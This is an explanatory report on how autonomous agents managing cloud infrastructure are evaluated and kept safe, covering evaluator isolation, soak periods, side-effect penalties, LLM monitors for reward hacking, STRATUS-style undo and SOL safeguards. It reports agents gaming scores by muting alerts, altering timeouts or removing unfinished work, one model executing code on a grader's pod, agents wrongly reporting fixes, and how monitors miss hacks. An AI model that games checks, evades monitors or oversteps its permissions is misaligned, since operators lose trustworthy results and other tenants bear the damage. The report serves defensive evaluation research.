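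Noise in measurements can let a change pass a limit that it actually violates. Suppose the 99th-percentile latency of the web service must stay below 200 milliseconds. After a change, its true value is 203, and measurements vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. One measurement has a 27% chance of falling below 200. If the agent can measure five times and needs only one pass, its chance of passing rises to 80%.

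The company can count every measurement instead of the best one, and give the agent a tighter limit than the real one. With a deadline of 5:30, the agent would have to leave the job 26 machines, so the margin would reduce the number it frees from seven to four. It seems reasonable to use limits for tenants who gain nothing from the agent's savings, and weights where the same team gets both the benefit and the loss. Either way, the score can protect the invoicing job and the ten spare machines only after someone has thought to include them.

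### Separating the agent from its evaluator

A good metric is of little use if the agent can change how the evaluator calculates it. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, trace the path from an agent's work to its score and set out seven conditions for trusting the result. In simplified form:

1. The agent can't see protected information, such as hidden test answers.
2. It can't change anything that belongs to the evaluator.
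3. Only the declared result passes from the agent to the evaluator.
4. The score comes from the evaluator's own output.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed results never count as a pass.
6. Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs don't reveal protected information or affect later scores.
7. An accepted result means what the designers intended.

Software can check the first six conditions, but the last needs judgement. An agent with broad rights over a cluster can easily break the second condition, because the alerting rules may be stored in the cluster it manages. The operator can keep those rules, and the programs that send test requests, under an account the agent can't use. The fifth condition matters because, if an agent stops a monitoring program to save money, the recorded errors drop to zero, and a careless evaluator would mistake the missing data for good health.

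Zheng and colleagues analysed six standard isolation mechanisms and found that running the evaluator in its own environment removes most of the exposure under the first four conditions, but none of the six helped with the fifth or the seventh. In one of their cases, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The evaluator was isolated and rebuilt the agent's files from scratch, but those files contained a setting that switched the proof checker off, so an invalid proof got full marks. A cluster could have a similar problem if an isolated evaluator sent its test requests to an address taken from a configuration file that the agent can edit.

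*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) enforces separation fairly strictly. The benchmark has 20 repair tasks on three applications: an online shop, a business-management program and a workplace chat system modelled on Slack. The agent works from one pod with narrow permissions and no general credentials for the cluster. It reads metrics and logs through a read-only interface, and network rules block its access to sites that host the applications' source code. Even so, in an earlier version Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grader's pod by sending it data that the pod automatically unpacked and executed. Fu and colleagues blame their own set-up, which had left out the criteria for a valid submission.

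In SREGym, Clark and colleagues let agents run any Kubernetes command, which is closer to the access an engineer has, and hide the fault-injection machinery behind a proxy. After a repair, SREGym checks the live system instead of its alerts, so an agent gains nothing by only silencing an alert. The checks cover how many client requests succeed, whether the application's processes are running, and whether the injected fault is gone.

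SREGym also has a second model grade the agent's written diagnosis, using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it extends. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Grading the diagnosis makes it harder for an agent to pass by restarting things until the system works. Fu and colleagues chose not to grade diagnoses, because automatic text matching was unreliable and they considered a grading rubric too subjective.

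Operators of real systems can keep their test requests secret and change them regularly. They should still tell the agent what limits it must meet, such as when invoices are due, so that it can plan around them. They should also restrict how often the agent can submit a change for testing, because each pass or fail reveals something about the hidden test. An agent that can resubmit indefinitely may eventually fit its change to the test.

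### A verdict after the agent has stopped

The timing of the verdict matters because an agent can hold a service together for as long as it is running, for example by restarting a failing program every minute. Incident-Arena therefore stops the agent before it measures anything:

1. The agent has up to an hour to make its repair, while a program sends traffic to the application. It can declare that it has finished at any time.
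2. The benchmark shuts down the agent's process.
3. At the start of the next full traffic cycle, a 180-second soak period begins. The outcome gate measures the share of traffic that the application handles successfully, along with latency and errors. The results must stay within bounds that the designers derived from the healthy application before any trials.
4. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data and guardrails are intact.

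The agent passes only if it gets through both gates. The agent can't see the checks, which follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Missing or malformed evidence counts as a failure.

The outcome gate alone would accept some harmful shortcuts, which the safety gate is meant to reject. For example, an agent could clear a backlog and immediately restore latency by deleting every waiting job, or end permission errors by giving a program far more access than it needs. In Fu and colleagues' table of verdicts, the agent passed the outcome gate but failed the safety gate in 990 of 3,000 runs. The exact number is doubtful, because the same table lists 87 more full passes than the paper's overall count, but the safety gate clearly makes a large difference.

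Fu and colleagues also tested the evaluator itself. On each task they ran a script with a known correct fix, which has to pass, and an agent that did nothing, which has to fail. The evaluator gave the right result both times on all 20 tasks. This rules out a check that nobody can pass and a fault that disappears by itself. It is weaker evidence against occasional errors, because each test ran only once per task in the reported experiment. If the evaluator wrongly rejected one correct fix in ten, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 would pass. The tests also don't show that the evaluator would accept a different but equally good repair.

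While developing the tasks, they also had agents try to cheat and fixed the weaknesses this revealed. They don't report how many attempts succeeded or whether any still work on the final version, so this is weaker evidence than the other two tests.

Another experiment shows why an agent's own check is a poor substitute for a soak period. Fu and colleagues changed a task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, its test write had succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. The outcome checks rejected all 11 repairs. The agents seem to have been honestly mistaken, but a score based on their reports would have rewarded the mistake.

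According to Fu and colleagues' comparison of the benchmarks, SREGym's published description doesn't mention a fixed soak period or restart test. But Clark and colleagues do write that checking for metastable failures requires continued observation of the system, to tell a recovery from a relapse.

Three minutes is still too short for most of the late harms described earlier. The 40-hour memory leak would use up only 2.5 MB in that time, and the safety gate's restart would then free it. An afternoon soak would miss the nightly invoicing job, and the Azure fault that engineers detected after more than 32 hours would almost certainly have passed the test. Repeating the trigger works better against retry storms, because it tests whether the system can now survive the event that brought it down. But it tests only that event, so an agent that had also removed the spare machines could pass.

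A longer soak would catch more problems, but an agent that had to wait two days after every change could do very little. A compromise is to give a provisional verdict after a few minutes and a final one after the next invoicing run or weekly peak. The agent could continue with low-risk work in between, provided that its score and any notes it keeps about what worked change if the final verdict is different.

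### Comparing the system before and after

*Why Cloud Agent Evals Need Side-Effect Measurement* (2026), a sales document for an auditing service, describes a simple way to check whether an agent stayed within its task. Before the run, testers list the changes the task calls for and the resources that must stay the same. They record the state of these protected resources before and after the agent works, and compare the two records. A run counts as safe only if the task succeeded and no protected resource changed.

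In the document's invented example, an agent that has to cut cloud costs correctly deletes an idle virtual machine, but it also deletes backup logs, stops the monitoring and changes a network rule that other services share. An ordinary test would record only the success, while the document's test also records the three unintended changes.

The other approach is to examine the agent's own actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects as

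W \ (A₁ ∪ A₂),

where W is the set of changes the agent made, A₁ is the set the user authorised, and A₂ covers routine bookkeeping. The backslash means "everything in W that is in neither of the other two". The study tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. But some requests were deliberately ambiguous, and on those any change counted as a violation because the agent should have asked first. On clear requests the figure was 4.1%. These rates may not apply to infrastructure, but the method does, because Kubernetes can log which account made each change.

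On a shared cluster, before-and-after records include everyone's changes. During an hour-long task, autoscalers and other teams might alter 200 settings while the agent alters six, and the records alone can't show which six were the agent's. They also miss any change made and reversed between the two records, such as a firewall rule that the agent opened for ten minutes.

A log of the agent's actions records who did what but not the consequences. The company authorised its agent to release idle machines, so the log would contain no violation even though the invoicing job had nowhere to run. A before-and-after comparison would reveal the problem if the company had listed the job's 30 machines as protected.

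It makes sense to use both methods, first listing the differences and then checking the log to see which ones the agent caused. Neither method detects interference through a shared cache, which changes no settings and shows up only in the neighbour's performance.

### Penalties for side effects

A list of protected resources covers only what its writers thought to include. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore looked for penalties that discourage side effects in general. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Deleting the only copy of a database gets a large penalty because no later action can restore it, while stopping a machine that can be restarted gets a small one.

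Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on if it took that action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how well it could do so if it did nothing at that step. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

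Suppose the 100-machine company uses two such goals, finishing the invoices by six in the morning and replacing ten failed machines. Each Q is the share of the goal the agent could achieve, and λ is 100. At two in the afternoon, the agent considers releasing all 40 idle machines for 40 points. If machines are scarce and the agent could rent back only ten by two in the morning, those ten could do 40 of the job's 90 machine-hours by the deadline. Q for the first goal would fall from 1 to 0.44. The penalty would be 56 points, more than the 40 gained, so the agent scores higher by keeping the machines.

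The example also shows two weaknesses. The second goal adds nothing to the penalty, because the penalty is calculated separately for each goal and the same ten machines could replace ten failed ones, even though they can't do both jobs at once. The other weakness is that the penalty would be zero if the agent could easily rent all 40 machines back. The formula measures what the agent could still achieve if it tried, but nobody has told the agent to rent machines for the invoicing job, so the invoices would still fail.

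Choosing a baseline for the penalty is also hard when other people are changing the system. If the baseline is the state at the start of the task, the penalty counts every change that anyone makes against the agent. When another team deploys a new version of its service, the agent could improve its score by reversing the deployment. Comparing with what would have happened without the agent avoids this in principle, but it requires predicting what the autoscalers, the other teams and the users would have done. A similar cluster that the agent doesn't manage can help with the prediction, but suitable pairs are rare, as they were in the Netflix experiment.

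Even with perfect predictions, the penalty would not distinguish needed changes from needless ones. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so restoring a broken service in a way that makes other goals easier to achieve counts as a side effect, just as breaking one does. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but some tasks require a permanent loss, such as deleting a customer's data at their request. Whether a change is needed depends on the task, and the penalty contains no information about the task. Designers can exempt the changes that a task calls for, but they would again have to write lists.

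Penalties seem most useful for choosing between ways of doing the same thing. If an agent can free seven machines by stopping them or by deleting them and their disks, both methods would favour stopping them. The evidence so far comes mainly from small grid worlds and a simple game, where researchers can calculate what would have happened otherwise, and a shared cluster would be a much harder test.

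### Language models as monitors

A monitor is a second model that reads the record of an agent's actions and looks for reward hacking. It can detect hacks that nobody wrote a rule for, and it doesn't need a list of protected resources. But hacks can be hard to find because the records are long and a hack may take up very little of them.

HackBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests whether monitors can find the exact commands that make up a hack. It has 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. In 41 records, the agent hacked without prompting. In the other 128, a model inserted a hack into an honest record and adjusted the later output to match.

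The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F₁ score, which combines the two figures for each record and then averages over the records, was 65 out of 100. The other seven models scored between 32 and 61. Every record contains a hack, so these results don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. They may also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because a model did the first screening for natural hacks, and any it missed are probably absent from the benchmark. Li and colleagues also mention that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly forbade it, so adding such an instruction is a simple but unreliable precaution.

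Hacks are easier to detect in shorter records. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 examples, excluding records longer than 32,000 tokens. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples. But the four strongest models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate when the agent had used tools over many turns, as an infrastructure agent does. Those four did worst on hacks that altered the test environment, such as changing a timeout to make a check pass. They classified 54% to 72% of these examples correctly, although there were at most 43 of them.

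A false-alarm rate of 2.2% can still be a problem if hacking is rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes, 100 of which are hacks, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It would also flag about 218 of the 9,900 legitimate changes, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

Honest failures are particularly hard to tell from hacks, because both can leave a good score on a bad result. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small order-processing task in which an agent could inflate its score by removing unfinished orders from the count or by marking them complete. The main comparison covered 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures:

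| Detector | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, cautious prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stricter prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

The rules did best because they described the two tricks that the agents used. A monitor is supposed to catch the tricks that no rule describes. In another set of runs, a script raised the score by adding extra orders to the count and completing them. The Gemini monitor usually described this accurately but never classed it as manipulation, in five runs and then in 25 more, even though its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The agents and monitors were small models and there were few runs, so a stronger model might well do better. Still, noticing an action and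 recognising it as a hack appear to be separate abilities.

Monitors also disagree with each other. Fu and colleagues had four models judge the Incident-Arena runs for signs of hacking. On the 2,272 runs that all four judged, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. The models agreed more closely on how to rank the runs by suspicion. This suggests that engineers should use a monitor to choose which records to read first, but should not let its verdict alone decide whether a change passes.

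A monitor that reads only the agent's record can't check what happened outside that record. Zheng and colleagues compared such a monitor with their own system, which also uses evidence from the test infrastructure, such as which files reached the evaluator and where the score came from. Their system was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that used a loophole from runs that only could have used one, while the monitor that read only the record was 36% accurate. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%, so the task probably involved more than a yes or no.

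A monitor on a live cluster has the same limitation. It can detect from the agent's record that the agent released 40 machines without checking who used them, but it also needs the invoicing job's own data to determine whether the invoices were ready the next morning.

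## Does the ability to undo changes keep an agent safe?

Scores, soak periods and monitors can show that a change was bad, but only after the agent has made it. If the agent can also undo its changes, a mistake does less damage and the next attempt starts from a known state. STRATUS, the group of agents that cleared alerts on ITBench by restarting pods, works this way. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, STRATUS can't leave a system worse than it found it, where "worse" means a higher severity score. Undo probably helps STRATUS repair more faults, but it protects users much less than the proof suggests, because a system can get worse in ways that the score doesn't count or that no rollback can reverse.

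### The rule

A severity score is a single number that sums up how unhealthy a system is. The one in STRATUS is

µ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × service-level violations + w₃ × lost capacity,

where lost capacity is the number of unhealthy nodes (machines in the cluster) and all three weights are positive. If the whole system is down, µ is infinite.

Two of the four agents in STRATUS, for detection and diagnosis, can only read. A third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them. The repair agent groups its commands into transactions, a term from databases for a series of steps that either all take effect or all leave no trace. Each transaction goes as follows:

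1. The agent records the state of the system, including µ.
2. It runs its commands in order.
3. It reads µ again. If the system is still up and µ has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression. It depends on three assumptions: only one agent at a time may change the system, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and no transaction contains more than K commands, with K set to 20.

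STRATUS's developers set K, the step limit, to 20 after varying the total number of steps that agents could take on AIOpsLab problems. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the problems with three steps and about 54% with ten, and the gains levelled off after 15. This experiment shows how many steps the agent needs, but it didn't measure how much harm the agent can do in 20 steps. A single command can stop every copy of a service, and K doesn't limit how long a command takes.

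Two of the paper's examples illustrate the rule. In the first, µ starts at 12. The agent takes a node out of use and moves its containers elsewhere, which raises µ to 18 before it falls to 9. Since 9 is no more than 12, the change stays. In the second, µ starts at 15. The agent stops a service, switches it to a faulty software image and starts three copies, while µ climbs to 24 and then 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old state and µ returns to 15.

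### The proof and what it assumes

Let b be the value of µ when STRATUS first detects the failure. The claim is that µ never exceeds b at any moment outside a transaction. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, µ = b.
- Suppose µ ≤ b now. If the next step only reads data, the system stays the same, so µ ≤ b still holds.
- If the next step is a transaction that STRATUS keeps, the new µ is no higher than the old one, which was at most b.
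- If STRATUS undoes the transaction, the system returns exactly to its old state, where µ was at most b.

The limit K only ensures that each transaction ends. More importantly, the argument holds whatever µ measures, so the value of the guarantee depends on how good a score µ is.

The second step also assumes that the system changes only when an agent in STRATUS changes it. On a live cluster, traffic grows and disks fail, so µ can pass b even if the agent does nothing. STRATUS may also undo a good repair if an unrelated disk fails during the repair and raises µ, or keep a bad one if an unrelated problem clears up in that time and lowers µ.

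### Rollback by recorded state

Exact undo is more realistic on Kubernetes than on most systems, because Kubernetes works from a description of what should be running. To undo a change, STRATUS restores the old description, and Kubernetes adjusts the running system to match. STRATUS stores the earlier state of each object it changes on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. If the agent has changed the same service twice, restoring the oldest state first would leave the service as it was between the two changes.

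STRATUS also tries to prevent changes that it couldn't reverse. It won't delete a namespace, which is a division of the cluster that may hold a whole application. Instead of deleting files, it moves them to a backup volume. Where Kubernetes allows it, the agent first simulates a command to check for errors.

### Does undo help the agent repair things?

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing parts of STRATUS and running it again on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, with GPT-4o as the model:

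| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed attempt left the system in a worse state for the next one. The gap of six problems between the first two versions is large for such a small test. If undo made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 5% of the time.

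The size of the benefit is less certain. STRATUS solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. With undo still in place, it solved 51.3% of the same problems at 0.2 and 33.3% at 0.8. Zero was the best of the five settings tried, so 69.2% is probably an overestimate.

The experiment also tests a slightly different rule from the formal one. As the paper describes it, STRATUS returns to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt, and an attempt succeeds if the alerts have cleared, test requests succeed and components are healthy. The formal rule would keep a change that fixed nothing but left µ the same. The result is therefore stronger evidence for starting afresh after a failure than for comparing µ.

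STRATUS solved nine of the 18 ITBench problems both with and without undo. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the restarts, which cleared many alerts without riskier commands. They argue that undo is still worth having because side effects that trigger no alert could otherwise build up unnoticed. This is only partly right, because undo removes side effects only when an attempt is reversed. A side effect that triggers no alert may not raise µ either, and it remains if the attempt passes.

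These results are from 2025 and used a model from 2024. In 2026, Clark and colleagues, four of whom also worked on STRATUS, ran it three times on each of SREGym's 90 problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults, the most of any agent they tested, and they credit undo and retry for the result. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6% on the same model, a difference of about eight runs in 270. The two agents also have different tools and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of undo.

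The results after a wrong diagnosis are better evidence that retrying helps. When STRATUS misdiagnosed a fault, it made 3.8 attempts on average, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis, and still repaired the fault 61.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Claude Code.

Clark and colleagues also tested the agents with noise, which are brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers. This changed the ranking. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed about the same at 76.3%. On the 13 problems with types of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, noise cut STRATUS from 59.0% to 30.8%.

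A rule that compares two readings should be sensitive to noise. SREGym starts two disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes, so the system is disturbed at least 40% of the time. At 40%, if the agent takes its two readings at unrelated moments, there is a 24% chance that only the second falls in a disturbance, which could make a good repair look harmful. There is the same chance that only the first does, which could make a useless change look helpful. These errors may explain part of the drop, but noise also led agents to the wrong diagnosis. With another model, Kimi K2.5, STRATUS did about as well with noise (41.9%) as without (40.4%), which counts against the explanation.

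### A lower score on a system that is no better

Suppose all three weights are 1, and a system has six alerts, four service-level violations and two lost nodes, so µ is 12. If the agent mutes five of the alerts, µ falls to 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, and under the rule STRATUS keeps the change, although the service hasn't improved. Muting an alert is reversible, so a ban on irreversible commands wouldn't prevent it. The undo agent could restore the alerts, but nothing would trigger it to do so.

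The muted alerts also make later changes look safer than they are. If a later change causes a problem that only those five alerts would detect, µ stays at 7 and STRATUS keeps that change too.

An honest agent can cause a similar problem because µ is a sum. Starting from the same 12, a change that clears three alerts but causes one new service-level violation gives 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, so STRATUS keeps it, even though it is probably worse for the customers whose service now misses its target. The operator could give violations a larger weight, or require that none of the three counts rises. The proof also works for each count separately. But the stricter rule would reject some good repairs, such as one that fixes four violations and sets off one minor alert.

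Even separate counts don't show how serious a violation is. If an operator promises that 99.9% of a service's requests will succeed, the service has one violation whether 1% or 50% of them fail. A change that raised the failure rate from 1% to 50% could therefore leave µ unchanged.

µ may not cover other tenants. In one of its AIOpsLab tasks, STRATUS is given the name of a single namespace, which holds a hotel-booking application, and works there. On a shared cluster, alerts for that application wouldn't cover its neighbours. The repair that took µ from 12 to 18 to 9 involved emptying a node. This moves every ordinary container on the node, whoever owns it, and makes the machines that receive them busier. If µ covers only the hotel application, the final 9 can be accurate even though another team's service is slower than before. Undo wouldn't help that team, because STRATUS would have no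 reason to reverse a repair that lowered µ.

### Harm during the attempt

The proof covers only the moments before and after a transaction. Chen and colleagues use "the hidden path of µ" for the values the score µ takes in between, because the other agents don't see them. Users still experience the effects. In another of the paper's examples, the agent upgrades a service by stopping all its copies, changing the software and starting three new ones. The score goes from 15 to 22 to 11, and the agent keeps the change because the score ends lower than it started. If the service normally receives 100 requests a second and is down for two minutes, 12,000 requests fail.

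Retries multiply this loss. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, and in the AIOpsLab repair problems it retried at least once in more than 80% of cases and at least five times in more than 30%. Ten attempts that each stopped the service for two minutes would lose 120,000 requests. If STRATUS undid the first nine and kept the last, µ would appear in the visible record as 15 nine times and then as 11.

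An operator could add a ceiling, so that STRATUS stops and undoes a transaction as soon as µ passes, say, 20. That would interrupt the faulty image at a µ of 24 instead of 30. It would allow the node repair, which peaks at 18, but would also stop the upgrade at 22, even though it would have worked. Replacing the copies one at a time would often avoid this tradeoff, because the service would stay up throughout.

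A severe failure can also disable undo itself. STRATUS rolls back changes by sending commands to Kubernetes, so it can't undo a transaction that has brought down the control plane.

### Harm after the verdict

STRATUS decides only once whether to keep its changes, when the commands have finished. Memory leaks, lost spare capacity and other late harms don't yet affect µ at that point, so STRATUS keeps the changes that cause them. The formal guarantee still holds when the harm arrives, because b is the severity at the start of each incident. If a repair brings µ from 12 to zero on Monday and causes an outage with µ = 30 on Wednesday, Wednesday's incident starts with b = 30. An agent could satisfy the rule in every incident while the incidents got steadily worse.

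A late rollback is also harder than an immediate one, because other changes have happened since. For example, the agent might record a service with ten copies, then install new software. Traffic then doubles, and an autoscaler raises the number of copies to 20. The surge also sets off alerts, so µ rises and STRATUS restores the recorded description, including its ten copies. The service now has half the capacity it needs until the autoscaler reacts. This example spans only minutes. After two days, the rollback might also remove another team's security fix.

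Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot handle several agents making changes at once. Their lock keeps the agents in STRATUS from interfering with each other, but autoscalers and engineers don't use it. In *SAFEFLOW*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol for agents that share resources. It logs every action and whether it has finished, makes agents take turns on shared resources, and tracks which steps depend on others, so that a failure leads to a rollback or a new plan only where needed. They designed it mainly for agents that use websites and applications. On a cluster, every program and person allowed to make changes would have to follow the protocol, which is difficult to arrange.

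### Changes that cannot be reversed

The state that STRATUS records is mostly Kubernetes's description of what should run, and it omits some of what happened while a new version was running. If a faulty version of an online shop charges customers in the wrong currency for three minutes, a rollback restores the old program in seconds, but the charges remain. A deleted pod's replacement also lacks anything the old pod held only in memory.

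Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, and mention data inside applications and interactions with outside systems as hard cases. They point out that modern cloud applications usually come with an operator program, which manages the application as Kubernetes manages containers, and suggest that STRATUS could use it to restore more of the state. This should work for settings such as the number of database copies, but it can't recall an email. They also concede that their list of forbidden commands may miss some destructive ones, and hope that research on guardrails will improve it.

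Some effects of an agent's actions can only be compensated for by a second action. A refund makes up for a wrong charge, but the customer has still gone without the money and may have paid an overdraft fee. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An operator could use these categories to decide which commands an agent with undo may run freely. Commands with irreversible effects need a check before they run, because checking afterwards can't help.

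### When the agent doesn't know what it did

An agent has to know whether an action happened to undo or retry it correctly, and sometimes it can't tell. For example, an agent sends a payment and the bank carries it out, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, as it would if the bank had never received the request, and if it tries again, it may pay twice.

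UndoBench tests this situation with 36 workflows in areas such as cloud management, databases and payments, which run against imitations of real services. The main experiment uses 12 workflows that the designers had held back from development. Each test consists of two runs with the same starting conditions, one of which goes normally while the other loses a confirmation just after the change has taken effect. Sah and colleagues count only the tasks that the agent completed in the normal run, so that they don't mistake inability to do a task for failure to recover. They then measure how many of those tasks the agent also completed after the fault, with every required effect happening exactly once.

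With two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks normally. They recovered in only 46.7% of those cases when the confirmation was lost. The experiment compared three ways of recovering:

| Method | Recovered | Tests with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed call | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Keep a journal of the agent's own actions | 43.9% | 51.7% |
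| Attach a key to each request | 53.5% | 45.4% |

The journal is the closest of the three to STRATUS's stack, and it hardly helped. It recorded what the agent had sent, but the agent couldn't check whether the other side had acted on it and had no prepared actions for reversing an effect. Sah and colleagues limited the journal this way on purpose, so the result doesn't show that every journal is useless. They left out full checkpoint-and-restore, partly because an agent can't take a snapshot of someone else's payment or cloud service. STRATUS's kind of undo is therefore unavailable in many of the cases where a lost confirmation matters most.

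A key is a label that the agent attaches to each request, and the receiving service ignores a second request with the same label. Only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported the keys, and on those three the agents always recovered without duplicates. The overall gain of about 11 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better with simple retries. They completed about 80% of the tasks normally and recovered in 21% and 22% of those cases. These recovery rates probably reflect the retry policy more than the models' judgement, because the policy repeated any call that returned an error, up to three times.

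When Sah and colleagues made all 12 workflows recognise keys, the same two models recovered in 97.2% of cases, up from 33.2%, with no duplicates. Most remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool. Because the benchmark computes the keys from the content of the request, the service would drop the second of two identical payments even if the task required both.

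Recovery depended as much on when the fault occurred as on the method used. When the connection failed before anything had changed, simple retries recovered 78.4% of the time with the commercial models, because there was nothing to duplicate. Multi-step changes that stopped halfway were the hardest to recover from. On the four workflows that allowed this test, simple retries, keys and the journal never recovered.

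A fourth method, which Sah and colleagues added after the main experiment, checks whether a change has happened before repeating it. It recovered in 25.9% of these half-finished cases, and all the recoveries were in one cloud workflow. There the agent saw that the new version of a service already existed, so it skipped the second deployment and moved the traffic to the new version. In a Git workflow, the interrupted step had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent didn't remove it. In a storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partly finished upload, so the agent sent the data again.

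These results all come from 12 workflows on imitation services, each run 20 times with a single fault per run. Repeating the workflows doesn't make the sample more varied. The mechanism is simple enough that the main finding should carry over to real systems, though the percentages may not.

The problem is smaller for an agent on Kubernetes as long as its commands set a value instead of adding to one. If a command to run 12 copies times out, the agent can send it again and still get 12, whereas repeating a command to add two copies to ten could give 14. Restoring a recorded description is also safe, because it gives the same result whether or not the lost command took effect. Three of the UndoBench workflows, for a cloud service, a database and a Git repository, avoided duplicates without any keys because a repeated change overwrote the first or the system refused it. Once the agent's work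 includes payments, messages or another company's service, the operator has to make sure the receiving side can recognise a repeated request, because the agent's own records can't show whether the first one arrived.

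## What safeguards protect a running system from bad data and bad decisions?

A rollback helps only after a bad change has been made, and it can't reverse every effect. Operators can also try to prevent bad changes or limit their effects. They can check the data and the model behind each decision and switch to a harmless action when a check fails. They can also restrict what any decision can do, whether or not the model is right. An agent on shared infrastructure probably needs both safeguards, because wrong but plausible readings can pass the checks, and some of the agent's data comes from people the operators don't know.

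### Microsoft's SOL

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, designed a framework of such checks for agents that run on individual Azure servers. They first surveyed the 77 agents already there and found that none learned on the server. They judged that 27 of them (35%) could benefit from learning there, including 18 that collected monitoring data, seven that watched for faults and two that assigned resources such as power and memory. Of the other 50, 25 configured the server, 23 ran services such as creating virtual machines, and two gave engineers access.

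A model that learns on the server adapts to whatever the customer is running, so nobody can fully test it in advance, and the safeguards have to work while it runs. SOL therefore splits each agent into two parts that run on separate schedules. The model part collects data and makes recommendations. The actuator part carries them out, and it still acts at regular intervals if no recommendation arrives. Developers have to write checks on the input data, the model's accuracy, the age of each recommendation and the agent's actual effect, and choose a safe action for when each check fails.

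One of their agents overclocks processors, or runs them faster than normal. This speeds up some programs but uses much more power and can shorten the hardware's life. The agent can't observe programs inside customers' virtual machines, so it counts overclocking as useful if the processor completes more instructions per second. It chooses between the normal speed of 1.5 GHz and overclocked speeds of 1.9 and 2.3 GHz. The safe action is always to run at 1.5 GHz.

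Suppose a virtual machine has been computing at 2.3 GHz and finishes its work just before the agent chooses a speed for the next second:

1. The agent reads the processor's counters every 100 milliseconds and discards impossible values. If a core can complete at most four instructions per cycle, for example, it can't exceed 9.2 billion a second at 2.3 GHz, so a reading of 12 billion must be an error. If too few valid readings remain, the agent recommends 1.5 GHz.
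2. With enough valid readings, it updates its policy. It then takes the speed the policy rates best 90% of the time, and otherwise tries one at random. Here the policy still favours 2.3 GHz.
3. It compares its recent rewards from overclocking with what it would expect at 1.5 GHz, averaged over ten seconds. If overclocking has done badly enough, SOL replaces the recommendation with 1.5 GHz, but the model keeps learning and can regain control. In this case the last ten seconds were useful, so the recommendation passes.
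4. The recommendation has an expiry time. If the model part falls behind, the actuator waits up to five seconds for a fresh one and then sets 1.5 GHz. This one arrives on time.
5. The actuator separately calculates the share of processor cycles that went into work, as opposed to halting or waiting. If the 90th percentile of this share over the last 100 seconds is low, it returns all cores to 1.5 GHz and ignores recommendations until activity picks up.

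The mistaken recommendation passes every check, and the idle machine runs at 2.3 GHz for a second. That does little harm, and the accuracy check should trigger within roughly ten seconds if the policy doesn't correct itself. The last check is much slower because the 90th percentile drops only after about 90 idle seconds out of 100, which keeps the check from reacting to short pauses. Engineers can also stop the agent at any time with a clean-up command that resets the cores, even if the agent has crashed.

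### Breaking the agent on purpose

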